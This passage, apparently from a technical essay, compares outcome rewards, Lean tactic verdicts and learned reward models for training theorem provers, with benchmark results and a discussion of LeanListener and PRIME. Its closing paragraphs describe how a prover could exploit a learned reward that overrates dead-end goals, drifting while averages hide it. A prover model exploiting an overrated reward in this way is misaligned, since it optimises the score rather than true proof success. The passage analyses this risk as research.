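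If one of four attempts succeeds, its tactics get 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In the failed attempts, the tactics before the error get −0.30 and the rest get −0.35, so most of the signal still depends on whether the whole proof worked. The difference between accepted and rejected tactics matters more when all four attempts fail, because outcomes alone then give GRPO nothing to learn from, while Lean's verdicts still rank rejected tactics below accepted ones.

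In the experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took less than a day on four graphics processors. The table gives the share of problems with at least one valid proof among 32 or 64 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
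| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

On miniF2F, the combination beat GRPO by 1.3 points, or about three problems. On ProofNet, it helped at 32 attempts but not at 64. Tactic scores alone barely improved the starting model on miniF2F, so even exact verdicts on single steps are a poor substitute for the outcome. Adding up the scores of later tactics, as many methods do with learned rewards, lowered the miniF2F result from 59.2% to 57.5%.

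Lean's verdicts also don't show whether an accepted tactic makes progress. In one failed attempt at a 2019 IMO problem about an unknown function f, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, then called `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic that can't reason about an unknown function. The `omega` call got the full penalty, while the nine substitutions got the milder penalty for accepted tactics in a failed proof, which a useful step would also have received.

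Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) also try to capture progress in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*. Their system, LeanListener, trains a tactic-by-tactic prover. It penalizes tactics that Lean rejects, rewards those that Lean accepts, and adds a further reward that depends on how many goals remain. They report that this feedback made the prover more accurate and efficient. Many of the original prover's failures came from invalid tactics, which such a reward can correct.

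LeanListener's reward still does not detect dead ends. The step from 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 + x = 5 is valid and leaves one goal, as before, so the reward would treat it as acceptable. A critic could in principle learn that such a goal cannot be proved, which is the main reason to use a learned score despite its risks.

LeanListener's reward comes from Lean, so it stays accurate as the policy changes, but distribution shift can still affect training. At each state, the policy proposes tactics and Lean evaluates them, and training then moves to the next state of a human proof. The policy therefore doesn't train on the states that its own unusual tactics would lead to. The tactics do come from the current policy, which Rajaee and colleagues found essential. Training on a fixed set of good and bad tactics was ineffective, even though Lean's evaluations of those tactics were still correct.

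### How much carries over to formal proving

PRIME's results should transfer best to models that write whole proofs, because Lean accepts or rejects each proof, just as each solution in PRIME ends with a right or wrong answer. If the policy started to favor a kind of argument that the reward model overrates, the reward model would train on the resulting failures with a label of 0.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* does not compare its method with a learned reward model, citing the lack of a known Lean dataset with correctness labels for single steps. PRIME and *RL Tango* both learn to score steps from outcomes alone, so such a dataset isn't necessary. An experiment could therefore compare the same prover trained with outcomes only, with Lean's tactic scores, with a fixed reward model, and with a reward model updated during training. Lean would measure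 the true success rate exactly, without a gold model that may itself make mistakes.

The transfer is less certain for provers that search tactic by tactic, because for most unfinished states Lean cannot determine whether a proof exists. Training a reward model would pose the same problem as training a critic, since labeling all of these states 0 makes the model underrate provable ones, and omitting them leaves overrated ones uncorrected.

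Hard theorems are a problem for both kinds of prover. PRIME samples four answers per problem and drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. If a prover succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a theorem, all four attempts fail 81% of the time. Dropping the theorem in those cases keeps training safe, but the policy then gets no partial credit on the theorems where it would help most.

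Keeping the groups would remove the protection that the exact reward gave in PRIME. When all four attempts fail, their exact rewards are equal and cancel out in the comparison, so only the learned scores distinguish the attempts. Suppose three attempts end in provable but difficult goals scored at 0.2, and the fourth ends in 2 + x = 5, scored at 0.9. Training would make the fourth attempt more likely, and the group would contain no successful proof to offset this. The failures could eventually lower the reward model's score for 2 + x = 5, but until then the policy would learn from the scores alone, as in the first round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

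A prover might keep improving on theorems it sometimes solves, where exact rewards guide it, while drifting on those it never solves, and an average over all theorems could hide this drift. A test of learned rewards in Lean would need separate scores for the two groups, as well as long searches from the highest-scoring unfinished states to find out how many have proofs.
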